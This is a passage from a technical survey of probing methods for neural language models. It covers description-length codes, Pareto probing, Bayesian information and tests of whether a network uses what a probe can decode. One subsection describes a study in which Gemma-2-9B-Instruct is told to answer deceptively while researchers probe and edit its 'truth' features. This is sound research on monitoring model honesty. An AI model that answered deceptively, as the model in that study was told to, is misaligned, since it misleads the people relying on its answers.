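At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. A context-free vector doesn't show whether *love* is a noun or a verb, but it does identify the word, which is enough to look up a tag that never changes. The code for the random tags is still 1.6 times as long as the code for the real ones, because the probe needs more bits to specify that lookup. At layer 1 it is more than five times as long.

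The pruned probes show the same contrast. Each probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. At layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units. That is about 40,000 weights, fewer than in an ordinary linear probe on the same vectors. The probe for the random tags kept 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units, or about 307,000 weights. At layer 2, the hidden layers had 75 and 41 units for the real tags and 308 and 481 for the random ones.

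Voita and Titov say that description length gives the "correct" result at layer 0 and accuracy does not. But the control task partly guarantees this result. Its tags are drawn independently at random, one per word type, and no code can send them in fewer bits than their entropy, on average. If a corpus had 40,000 word types and each tag had 4 bits of entropy, any code for the random tags would need at least 160 kilobits on average, whatever network supplied the vectors. Real tags follow rules that cover many words, so a code for them can be much shorter. The comparison shows that real tags are more regular than random ones given ELMo's vectors. To find out what ELMo contributed, we need to compare code lengths for the real tags between layers and between networks.

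On that comparison, layer 1 ranks above layer 2, with a code of 85 kilobits against 103. Selectivity ranked layer 2 higher for a linear probe because random tags are harder to learn from layer 2, but that difficulty doesn't affect the code length for the real tags. Subtracting the real tags' code length from the random tags' also ranks layer 2 higher, at 509 kilobits against 385. A researcher who wants to know which layer makes parts of speech easier to learn should compare the code lengths for the real tags.

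Description length is steadier than accuracy when two layers have similar accuracy. With one random seed, layer 1 scored 97.48 percent and layer 2 scored 97.31. With another, the order reversed, with scores of 97.38 and 97.48. The code lengths for the two layers differed clearly with all five seeds. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe sizes. At layer 0, eight of the ten probes had higher accuracy on the random tags, but the code for the real tags was always shorter. At layer 1, the variational code stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits for the real tags but ranged from 468 to 648 for the random tags, so its length was less stable on the control task. All ten probes had one or two hidden layers, so the experiment doesn't show that a linear probe would give similar lengths.

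### Trained and untrained networks

An untrained network is a more informative baseline for measuring the network's contribution. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors at layer 0 but replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. They compared the two networks on seven tasks with a smaller probe. Semantic role labelling means identifying who did what to whom, coreference means deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, and relation classification means identifying how two named things are connected. The table gives the lengths of the variational codes in kilobits.

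| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1, trained | Layer 1, untrained | Layer 2, trained | Layer 2, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 483 | 209 | 273 | 252 | 273 |
| Constituents | 1,181 | 603 | 877 | 719 | 875 |
| Dependency labels | 158 | 80 | 103 | 94 | 103 |
| Named entities | 40 | 27 | 34 | 30 | 34 |
| Semantic roles | 411 | 228 | 306 | 272 | 306 |
| Coreference | 57.4 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 56.8 | 54.3 |
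| Relations | 11.5 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 9.7 |

Training shortened the code at layer 1 on every task, most of all on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. At layer 2 the differences are smaller. For parts of speech, training shortened the code by only 21 kilobits out of 273. On coreference, the untrained network has the shorter code, although a probe is more accurate on the trained one (92.2 percent against 90.4).

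The online code gives the trained network a larger advantage in both of these cases, with 216 kilobits against 294 for parts of speech and 55 against 65 for coreference. Voita and Titov say that the two codes agree, which is true of most rankings, but here the codes differ on the size of an effect and, in one case, on its direction. Blier and Ollivier had found that variational codes compressed image data much less than online codes did, and Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method was the reason.

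Random layers above the word vectors also cut the part-of-speech code, from 483 kilobits to 273, because they mix in information about neighbouring words. The trained layer 2 cut it to 252 kilobits, so the random layers achieved 91 percent of the trained layer's saving. Voita and Titov conclude that an untrained network gains at most half as much from context as a trained one. They measure the gain by the compression ratio, which is the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the probe's code. Their variational figures for this layer don't support this conclusion, because the ratio rises from 23.4 at layer 0 to 41.4 without training and 44.7 with it. A short code therefore needs to be compared with an untrained baseline, just as a high accuracy does.

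### The amount of data can change the ranking

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that which representation gives the shorter code can depend on how many labels are sent. Suppose the label is 1 when some fixed subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s, which is XOR when the subset has two bits. One representation holds a noisy copy of the label, and the other holds the raw bits. With few examples, the noisy copy gives the shorter code because a probe can use it immediately. With enough examples, a learner that can solve systems of equations works out which raw bits matter and stops making mistakes, so the raw bits give the shorter code.

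The ranking of ELMo's layers also changed with the amount of labelled data. On 461 labelled words, the online code was shortest for layer 0, 12 percent shorter than for layer 1. On 474,838 words, it was shortest for layer 1, 43 percent shorter than for layer 0. Both rankings are valid, because layer 0's context-free vectors are easier to learn from at first, but they can't resolve ambiguous words, and mistakes on those words add up over a large corpus.

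To remove the dependence on the size of the dataset, Whitney and colleagues ask how costly it is to reach a stated level of performance. The researcher picks a tolerance τ, and the *surplus description length* counts only the loss above it:

surplus = Σ max(0, loss after i examples − τ)

With a tolerance of 0.2 bits per label, the invented example with 16 labels has a surplus of 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.2 bits. Further labels at 0.1 bits each would lengthen the ordinary code without adding to the surplus. For ELMo, with a tolerance of 0.1, the surplus was about 2,800 at layer 1 and 7,100 at layer 2, while layer 0 never reached the tolerance. With only 461 words, no layer reached it, so the method gave only lower bounds and did not identify a best layer.

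This is an improvement if the researcher has a good reason for the tolerance she sets. She still has to choose a probe and a way of training it, and Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that every measure they consider depends on that choice.

### Trading accuracy against complexity

Description length adds a measure of the probe's complexity to a measure of its errors, so it needs a relative weight for the two. In the variational code, the prior sets that weight. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that a researcher can always "hack" the prior to make the probes she favours look simple. They propose reporting accuracy and complexity separately, and try several measures of complexity.

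One measure of the complexity of a linear probe softmax(Wh) is the *rank* of W. A probe of rank 3 computes all its tag scores from three weighted sums of the entries of h. The rank is the number of nonzero *singular values* of W, which measure how strongly W stretches vectors along each of its main directions. The *nuclear norm*, a smoother alternative to the rank, is the sum of the singular values. The researcher adds λ times the nuclear norm to the training loss and varies λ to get probes of different complexity.

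Another measure of complexity works for probes of any architecture. The researcher shuffles the labels among the individual words of the corpus, trains the same type of probe on the result, and records its accuracy on the training data. Since the shuffled labels have no pattern to learn, this accuracy shows how much the probe can memorize.

A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes together form the *Pareto frontier*. The area under the frontier, called the *hypervolume*, summarizes it in one number. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and one probe has a complexity of 0.2 and an accuracy of 0.6, while another has a complexity of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.8. The hypervolume is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58. A third probe with a complexity of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.75 does not change the hypervolume, because the second is both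 simpler and more accurate. If complexity is measured by the nuclear norm, which has no upper limit, the researcher must choose a cutoff. Pimentel and colleagues used 400 for their simpler tasks, and they recommend showing the whole frontier along with the hypervolume.

One study compared BERT with fastText and with one-hot codes. If only simplicity mattered, the one-hot code would win, because a very simple probe can do little more than use the word's identity, which is exactly what a one-hot code supplies. Looking up each word's most common tag is right for 86 percent of words in English and 87 percent in Finnish. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot codes together beat BERT on parts of speech at every level of the nuclear norm.

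This is a strong objection to judging a representation only by what very simple probes can do with it, but the experiment makes the one-hot code look better than it should. Pimentel and colleagues trained the word vectors behind the one-hot codes together with the probe but kept BERT's vectors fixed. The penalty applies only to W, so whatever the trained vectors learned about parts of speech didn't count as complexity.

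Pimentel and colleagues argue that labelling one word at a time is too easy to reveal what a contextual network adds. They therefore probed for full *dependency parsing*, in which the probe must find the word that each word in the sentence depends on. The probe receives each word's vector but has no mechanism of its own for combining context. The hypervolumes use memorization of shuffled labels as the measure of complexity. Each word type has one random vector.

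| Language | BERT | fastText | Random vectors | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

On parsing, BERT leads clearly in English, Finnish and Basque, and narrowly in Turkish. In Marathi, which has a very small corpus, fastText is slightly ahead. On parts of speech in English, the same measure gives BERT 0.79 and fastText 0.75, so parsing, the harder task, separates them much better. Switching to parsing still doesn't make simplicity a good criterion, because when the nuclear norm is the measure, the most tightly restricted probes get their best results from one-hot codes.

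### What a reader can learn from limited data

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, by Pimentel and Cotterell, moves the restriction from the probe to the data. It considers a reader who has prior beliefs about how the representation R relates to the variable Z and updates them on N labelled examples. Let H_N(Z | R) be the reader's cross-entropy on new data when she sees the representation, and H_N(Z) her cross-entropy when she doesn't. The *Bayesian mutual information* is

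I_N(R → Z) = H_N(Z) − H_N(Z | R)

The invertibility theorem relied on the rule that processing can't add information, which fails here. A simplified version of the paper's counterexample shows why. Suppose a reader who doesn't know the population average must predict whether a number is above it. If someone first subtracts the average from every number, she only needs to check the sign. The subtraction is reversible, so it leaves ordinary mutual information unchanged, but it improves her predictions. With enough examples she would learn the average herself, and the advantage would disappear.

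A trained network can likewise reduce the data a reader needs, by doing work she would otherwise have to learn to do. As N grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information if the true probabilities are among those the reader considers possible. Otherwise, it approaches the usable information for her family of predictors. The measure therefore connects two definitions that led to opposite advice about probes. For an ideal reader, all networks that give different inputs different representations reach the same value, but they can differ in how much data she needs to reach it.

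Bayesian mutual information can also be negative. When Pimentel and Cotterell probed for dependency labels in English with very few examples, vectors from BERT and similar networks made the probe's predictions worse than if it had ignored them, because it overfitted their many dimensions. fastText's vectors improved its predictions from the start. On parts of speech, random word vectors were the hardest to learn from but slowly came close to fastText as the data grew. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was the most informative in English. In Basque, Marathi and Turkish, BERT was about as informative as fastText.

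Pimentel and Cotterell use these curves to reject the earlier call for harder tasks, which Pimentel had joined. Even part-of-speech tagging is hard when examples are scarce, so researchers can see differences between representations without changing the task. They also argue that their measure has an advantage over description length, which keeps growing with the dataset. They show that surplus description length also grows without limit if the tolerance equals the true entropy and the probe's weights are continuous, but a looser tolerance that the probe can reach avoids this.

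Their experiments are less Bayesian than the theory, which requires averaging over all plausible settings of a probe's weights. This was too hard to compute, so they trained ordinary probes with a penalty on large weights. They plotted something close to a standard learning curve, expressed as bits saved. The online code adds up the losses along such a curve, while Bayesian mutual information is the number of bits saved at one point on it.

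### Whose effort is it?

All these measures depend on the probe as well as on the network. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, accept this and treat the representation and the probe together as a single model. They score the pair by its *evidence*, the probability it gives to all the labels when averaged over the prior on the probe's weights. By the chain rule of probability,

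−log₂ p(z₁, …, zₙ) = −Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁)

with every probability also conditional on the representations. The right-hand side is an online code that sends one label at a time, and a variational code with the same prior can never be shorter than it on average. Evidence and description length are thus closely related.

To compare networks fairly, Immer and colleagues gave each representation the probe with the highest evidence for it, chosen from a family that includes linear and neural probes. Across 28 tasks, random representations never beat pretrained ones. Random representations did best with a linear probe, while BERT sometimes needed a nonlinear one, so using the same probe for both could have given misleading results. On some grammatical tasks, fastText beat BERT.

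Choosing the best probe for each network removes one arbitrary decision, but someone still has to pick the family and its priors, and that choice can matter a lot. In the toy network, a linear probe can read the XOR of a and b from the second layer as a + b − 2ab, so it needs a weight of −2 on the third number, ab. Suppose the layer held ab/10 instead. A later layer could keep the network's output the same by multiplying its own weight on that number by ten. The linearly usable information would also still be one bit, provided the family puts no limit on the weights. But the probe would now need a weight of −20. Under a bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 1, the description length of that weight would rise from about 9 bits to about 291, if the weight had to be accurate to within 0.01 before the change and 0.1 after it. A different prior might give a much shorter description. The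 extra bits would reflect the prior and the scale at which the layer held the product, not a failure by the network to compute something.

The online code has no explicit prior over weights, but it doesn't avoid the problem. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which applies the code to the fine-tuning of neural networks, notes that the code's length depends on the learning algorithm. A probe that starts from small weights and moves them in small steps will take longer to reach a weight of −20 than a weight of −2.

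Effort therefore depends on the probe and the dataset as well as the network's vectors, but it can still support a claim about the network. If the same probe learns constituents from the same corpus with 603 kilobits on trained ELMo and 877 on an untrained copy, training changed the vectors in a way that helps that probe. A claim that the network encodes constituents *in general* needs the result to hold for other reasonable probes too. Someone who only wants to know which vectors to build a tagger on can probe with the kind of classifier she plans to use, so the dependence on the probe is no drawback for her. Whitney and colleagues and Immer and colleagues were interested in this practical question.

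Recent studies use description length mostly to compare representations. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the online code to examine how language models encode gender. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies it to features of speech sounds in models that inflect words, and divides the length of the uniform code by that of the online code to make languages with different numbers of sounds comparable. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses a description-length probe to test explanations of which parts of a prompt a language model relied on.

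The subphoneme study prefers this method because it takes the probe's complexity into account and is more robust than accuracy. Those are fair reasons, but a compression score still has to be compared with a baseline. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a model of time series, adds a control task on the assumption that a selective probe will compress the real labels but not the control labels. A probe on any layer of ELMo would fail that test with Hewitt and Liang's random tags, because words recur and the probe can learn their tags. Voita and Titov's codes for those tags were 7 to 19 times shorter than the uniform code.

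The choice of probe would be less arbitrary if it were based on the network's own architecture. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that reads the representation. The last layer of a language model feeds a linear map and a softmax, so its probe should be linear, while an earlier layer may call for a more expressive one. The principle determines the probe's architecture but not its weights, which are still learned from the researcher's labels, so the result measures only how much information the component *could* use.

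## The view that a network encodes only what it uses

On the strictest view of encoding, a network encodes a variable only if its later computation uses the information, and if the information can be wrong in a way that causes the network to make errors. A probe can show that later layers could use the information, but not that they do.

The view comes from the philosophy of cognitive science, where people explain what a system does by saying that it represents something. According to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, many such explanations rest on internal states that correlate with the world, or correspond to it in some other way that the system can exploit. These states interact in internal processes that help the system perform some task. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across four fields, describes the weakest alternative, on which any internal state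 that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information has any effect. A person's heart rate would then represent how excited she is, though few people would explain her behaviour by saying that it does.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the philosophical idea into tests for language models. In one of her examples, a version of BERT trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that BERT misclassified *waltzes* as a verb. Showing that a probe can read parts of speech from some layer isn't enough to support this explanation. The layer's information about the word must also affect BERT's output and be capable of being wrong.

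Harding divides the network at a chosen layer into an upstream part, which produces the vector h, and a downstream part, which turns h into an output. A task is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. She proposes three criteria, *Information*, *Use* and *Misrepresentation*, for saying that the layer represents a variable Z relative to that task.

The Information criterion requires the layer's vectors to carry information about Z, and Harding counts it as met if someone can find a successful probe. Nearly every layer carries information about a great many variables, so this criterion excludes little, and Harding's account relies mainly on the Use criterion to exclude variables.

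Use requires the network to perform the task with the help of that information. The test is to reduce the information about Z in h, leave h otherwise unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. One difficulty is that nobody knows how the downstream part decodes Z. Harding therefore considers every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in for it, and requires the edit, a, to make all of them less certain:

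H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here g(h) is the probabilities the probe assigns to the labels, and H is their entropy. An edit that left a probe equally confident in the wrong label would fail the test, because entropy measures how certain the probe is, whether or not it is right.

The use-based view therefore still requires a choice of probes to stand in for the network's own decoding. Harding suggests that they should be linear and no larger than necessary, but she treats the full answer as an open problem. If the network decodes Z in a way that none of the chosen probes resembles, the edit may leave intact the information that the network uses.

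The other difficulty is that one vector carries information about many variables. In "The man with the children [MASK] at us", BERT correctly gives *waves* a higher probability than *wave*. To test whether it uses the grammatical number of each noun, a researcher must remove number without damaging the information about which noun is the subject, because damage to either could produce the wrong verb form.

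The misrepresentation criterion requires that a vector can, in principle, represent Z incorrectly for some input. Its purpose is to explain the network's failures. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network whose internal state normally tracks whether two faces show the same expression. If the state takes the value for "same" when the expressions differ, and the network then gives the wrong answer, it is natural to say that the network misrepresented the faces and that this helps to explain the error. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) interprets the criterion more practically, as requiring that researchers can intervene on what the activations represent.

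*Representation in large language models* (2025) links representation to use but argues that misrepresentation need not be a criterion, because representation and misrepresentation don't explain success or failure by themselves. This disagreement matters little for probing, because a probe's score doesn't establish Use either.

### A perfect probe on an unused variable

Suppose the toy network's output copies the value of a from its second layer, (a, b, ab). A linear probe can read the XOR from that layer without error, as a + b − 2ab. If b changes from 0 to 1 while a stays at 1, the second layer moves from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) and the XOR flips, but the output is still 1. The XOR is therefore present in the layer and linearly decodable, but has no effect on the output.

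The same network shows how easily an intervention can go wrong. A common way to erase a variable is to remove the part of the vector that lies along a probe's direction. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

h → h − (v · h)v

The probe for the XOR has weights (1, 1, −2), so the edit turns (1, 0, 0) into (5/6, −1/6, 1/3), and the output falls from 1 to 5/6. The output changes because the probe's direction overlaps with the direction that holds a, so this test alone could wrongly suggest that the network uses the XOR. The edit is also incomplete. No linear probe can read the XOR from the four edited vectors, but a nonlinear probe can, because the vectors all still differ.

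### Early evidence: decodable but not needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can find a property that a network did not need in training. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

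They then froze both networks and trained a nonlinear probe, with a hidden layer of 200 units, to tell past tense from present. No word that carried the tense appeared in both the probe's training and test data, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing verbs. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object. The table gives the probe's percent accuracy on a network that averages the states of a recurrent layer, where guessing would score 50.

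| Property | Initial word vectors | Ordinary training | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Subject number | Pretrained | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Object number | Pretrained | 76.11 | 75.48 |
| Tense | Random | 63.75 | 63.07 |
| Subject number | Random | 68.50 | 69.12 |
| Object number | Random | 63.89 | 63.77 |

Holding the property constant barely changed the probe's accuracy. Starting from random word vectors lowered it a lot, so much of what the probe found had come from the pretrained vectors rather than the task. Even without the pretrained vectors, though, the probe did better than guessing.

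In an artificial task, each input was a pair of strings of the letters a and b, and the correct answer was "yes" if both strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c had no connection with the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, which suggests that large networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

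These results show that a variable can be decodable without being needed in training. They are weaker evidence about whether the network uses the variable, because Ravichander and colleagues compared networks without changing any activations, and a network can respond to a variable even if training never rewarded it for doing so. Some present-tense sentences also probably remained after filtering, because the automatic tense labels matched the probing benchmark's labels on only 89 percent of sentences.

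In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested use more directly with *amnesic probing*, which removes the information a probe has found and measures the effect on the network's predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports the main finding, that a probe's score on a property need not correlate with the property's importance for the task. It adds that later researchers have required such an edit to remove the target property completely and leave unrelated information alone. The edit to the toy network met neither requirement.

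### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari and colleagues tested which parts of a probe's direction matter. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, true and false statements and told it to answer deceptively. The model replied "True" or "False". A linear probe at layer 20 separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

They then split the layer's vectors into parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection, here 16,384:

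h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of one *feature*, and fᵢ is how active that feature is on that input. If the probe's weights are w, its score is roughly the sum of fᵢ(w · dᵢ). The features with the largest w · dᵢ, ignoring the sign, are those nearest the probe's direction.

Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the features by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. They then subtracted sets of 16 features from the layer and counted how many answers flipped.

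| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| 16 features nearest the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| 16 features the output is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features nearest the probe's direction moved the probe's score three times as much as the features high on both lists, but flipped half as many answers. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to what the model relies on. The researchers also trained logistic-regression probes with different penalties on large weights. Accuracy on the training data stayed at 98 percent or above, but the most heavily penalized probe shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the unpenalized one. Very different probes can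 thus read the same variable almost equally well, and the model need not read it the way any of them does.

The paper's title claims more than this. Removing the truth probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 percent of the answers, so the direction affects behaviour. Removing the features that contribute most to the probe's score flipped nearly as many. The ranking that ignored how active each feature is did badly. A feature can lie close to the probe's direction but rarely be active.

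It's also unclear what the model uses the direction for. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features high on both lists, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Those features push the model towards saying "True", but this doesn't show that they help it judge what is true. All these results come from one layer of one model.

### Counting objects in images

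Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, report mismatches in both directions. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch, plus a summary vector called the CLS token, from which it computes its answer.

To test whether the network used the information in a vector, they copied the vector from the network's run on one image into its run on another, which is called *activation patching*. Suppose one image contains objects A and B, and the other contains only A, which looks the same in both. Copying A's vector from the two-object run into the one-object run at a middle layer changed the network's count from 1 to 2, even though linear probes on the object vectors in the middle layers predicted the total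 poorly. In the final layers, the probes were right more than 90 percent of the time, but patching the object vectors no longer changed the count. On the CLS token, probe accuracy exceeded 90 percent in the middle layers, but patching changed the count only in the final ones.

The finding that final-layer object vectors are decodable but inert is easy to believe. The network answers from the CLS token, so an object's vector can affect the answer only if a later layer passes its information to that token. Huang and Chang suggest that the CLS token is inert in the middle layers because the network is still writing new information into it, which would weaken the effect of anything they copied there.

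The evidence for the opposite mismatch, vectors that are causal but weakly decodable, is less secure. The probe was tested on predicting the exact count out of ten, while an object's vector might carry only something coarser, such as "more than one". Huang and Chang's patching results suggest this, since copying one object's vector from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the count to 2 but never to 3. A linear probe might also have done better with more examples, because the dataset had only 1,000 images, a quarter of them held out for testing, and each vector has 768 entries. Huang and Chang confirmed the patching results on 20 pairs of images, all from the same synthetic task.

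### Removing a visual direction from text-only reasoning

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave text-only tasks to models trained on both images and text. One task was to follow written directions and say whether they lead back to the starting point. Another was to evaluate logical expressions built from *true*, *false*, *and* and *or*.

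In Chameleon-7B, researchers removed each hidden state's component along the direction from the average vector for image tokens to the average vector for text tokens. At layer 5, this cut accuracy on navigation by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logic by 5.6. At layer 20, the same edit changed navigation accuracy by less than one point. None of 20 random directions matched the effect when the researchers removed equally large components from the first eight layers, so the size of the edit alone does not explain it. Yet a linear probe distinguished prompts from the two tasks with an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers.

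The probe scored perfectly in every layer and the edit had an effect in only a few, but the probe and the edit concern different variables. The probe only had to tell the tasks apart, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to the tasks' different vocabularies. So the experiment shows that a probe's accuracy can be useless for finding where a computation happens, but not that the model carries information about space through 32 layers and uses it in only a few.

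A second model, BAGEL, allows a closer comparison because the researchers probed and removed the same direction. BAGEL has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. At layer 27, a probe given only one number, the activation's position along the understanding pathway's image–text direction, told the two tasks apart with 73 percent accuracy. Removing that direction from layers 21 to 27 did not selectively impair navigation.

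In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with the largest effect on behaviour was a poor one for a probe. Removing this direction at layer 8 cut accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points and left a logic task unharmed. A probe restricted to it distinguished navigation from logic with only 54 percent accuracy, while probes restricted to random directions averaged 82.5 percent. The comparison is not decisive, because removing the direction hardly affected navigation in this model.

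### A direction that does control the output

Decodable directions sometimes steer the output, as the directions for "mine" and "yours" did in the Othello network. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found another case in Qwen 3.5-2B, a small multilingual model with 24 layers. Srivastav computed the principal components of each layer's hidden states for 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. These components are the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and Srivastav chose the one that best separated the two languages. A linear probe could also use this direction, although Srivastav did not train a probe to find it.

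Without steering, the model answered English prompts with no Chinese characters. When Srivastav added a multiple of the direction to the hidden states at layer 18, 99.4 percent of the characters were Chinese. Adding random vectors of the same size produced 2.7 percent Chinese characters. The method also turned Chinese answers into English ones, and it worked between English and Spanish, which share a script. It also worked in Llama-3.2-1B, although random vectors added in that model's late layers caused some drift between languages.

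That comparison used a push five times the average distance between the two languages. On its own, it shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the model normally uses it. Smaller pushes are more convincing. At layer 17, a push of three times the average distance produced output that was 94.9 percent Chinese characters, with little repetition.

Removing the direction tests more directly whether the model ordinarily relies on it. On Chinese prompts, 89 percent of the characters in the model's answers were Chinese. Removing the language component at an early or middle layer didn't change that figure, but removing it at the last layer cut it to 17.6 percent, and the model reverted to English. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction at the end of its computation. At the earlier layers, the model either doesn't use the direction or can recover the information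 from somewhere else.

### If removing the variable changes nothing

A researcher can still defend the claim that a network encodes a variable after an intervention has had no effect, by arguing that the network uses the variable for something else. On Harding's account, a vector that carries the subject's grammatical number may represent number when a model chooses a verb but not when it judges whether a review is positive, even if the vector is the same in both cases. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general and so less able to explain. Ravichander and colleagues concede that if someone reuses a network's vectors for another purpose, what the vectors contain matters, however it got there.

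This is a good reason not to conclude from one task that the model never uses the variable, but showing that the model does use it requires evidence from another task. Zhang and colleagues report what looks like a clear case of a model failing to use information it has. In Emu3, another of their models, a linear probe predicted whether the endpoint lay ahead of or behind the start with 90.4 percent accuracy, while the model answered only 12 to 18 percent of the same navigation questions correctly. They conclude that the model's failure can't be due to a missing representation. But the probe did best at the embedding layer, before the model had done much processing, so the probe itself may have computed the endpoint from the words in the prompt.

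Removing a variable can also fail to show that a network uses it if the network stores more than one copy. Suppose a layer holds two copies of a, and the next neuron switches on if their sum is above 0.5. When a is 1, setting either copy to zero leaves the neuron on, because the sum is still 1. Only removing both copies reveals that the neuron depends on a. Zhang and colleagues suspect similar redundancy in Emu3, where removing the image–text direction from the first eight layers and, separately, from the last eight damaged the same tasks to very similar degrees. Each removal did some harm, so if there are two copies, neither fully replaces the other.

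Whether a variable counts as used also depends on the inputs. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) from the toy network's first layer gives 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Changing b changes the output only if a is 1, so a researcher who tested only inputs with a = 0 would conclude that the neuron ignores b. Tiwari and colleagues' results also varied across twelve categories of statement. Removing the same 16 features flipped 24 percent of the answers about Spanish–English translations and none of the answers about classes of animals. They suggest that in the categories without flips, the model's preference was too strong for a small edit to reverse. A researcher who counts only flipped answers would miss an edit that weakened the preference without reversing it.

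Interventions can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues removed an image–text direction from Chameleon-30B at 19 combinations of layers and strengths and found no effect. When they estimated the direction again from real images, removing it cut navigation accuracy by 33.6 points.

### What would settle the question

Suppose a researcher wants to test the suggestion that BERT rejected the sentence about waltzes because it treated *waltzes* as a verb. She would first choose the task, here judging grammar, and collect many sentences whose grammaticality depends on the part of speech of one word. She would then look for an edit that makes every plausible probe for part of speech uncertain about that word but leaves probes for other properties, such as number and sentence structure, scoring as well as before. If this edit made BERT's judgments much worse than random edits of the same size did, that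 would be evidence that BERT uses information about part of speech.

Replacing the information is a more demanding test than removing it. If the explanation is right, changing the layer's reading of *waltzes* from verb to noun should make BERT accept the sentence. Changing a noun's reading to verb in a sentence that BERT correctly accepts should make BERT reject it. General damage can make a network worse, but it is unlikely to both correct errors and produce new ones exactly where the hypothesis predicts. Such a result would also meet the Misrepresentation criterion, because it would link a particular wrong reading to a particular wrong answer.

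Showing that a network does not use a variable takes more work than showing that it does. Ravichander and colleagues note that if a network keeps its accuracy after a variable is removed, it did not need that variable for the task. But the network may have been using the copy that was removed, and kept its accuracy because it had another. To rule out use, a researcher would have to remove the variable from every layer and word position that might hold a copy, try a wide range of inputs, and measure changes in the output probabilities as well as in the final answers. For the toy network, four inputs and the output weights are enough to show that it ignores the XOR. For a language model, she could conclude at most that the variable made no measurable difference on the tasks, inputs and edits she tried.

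## How much is linearly decodable without any learning

If a layer never gives two inputs the same vector, it contains every variable that the input determines, so finding one there isn't evidence that training achieved anything. Linear decodability is a stricter test because a linear probe can't use a table of every possible sentence, but a linear probe can also succeed on vectors that training did nothing to arrange. The vectors may have so many dimensions that almost any labels fit, a random nonlinear layer may happen to compute the variable, or the variable may already be linearly decodable from the input.

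### Enough dimensions fit any labels

Cover's theorem counts the ways in which a flat surface can divide a set of points into two groups. Its usual source is a 1965 paper by Thomas Cover, but Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already given a proof and credited earlier ones to several other people. The theorem assumes that the points are in *general position*, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent, where d is the number of dimensions. There are 2ᴺ ways to give N points yes-or-no labels. A flat surface through the origin can achieve

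C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

of them, where (n choose i) is the number of ways to pick i things out of n.

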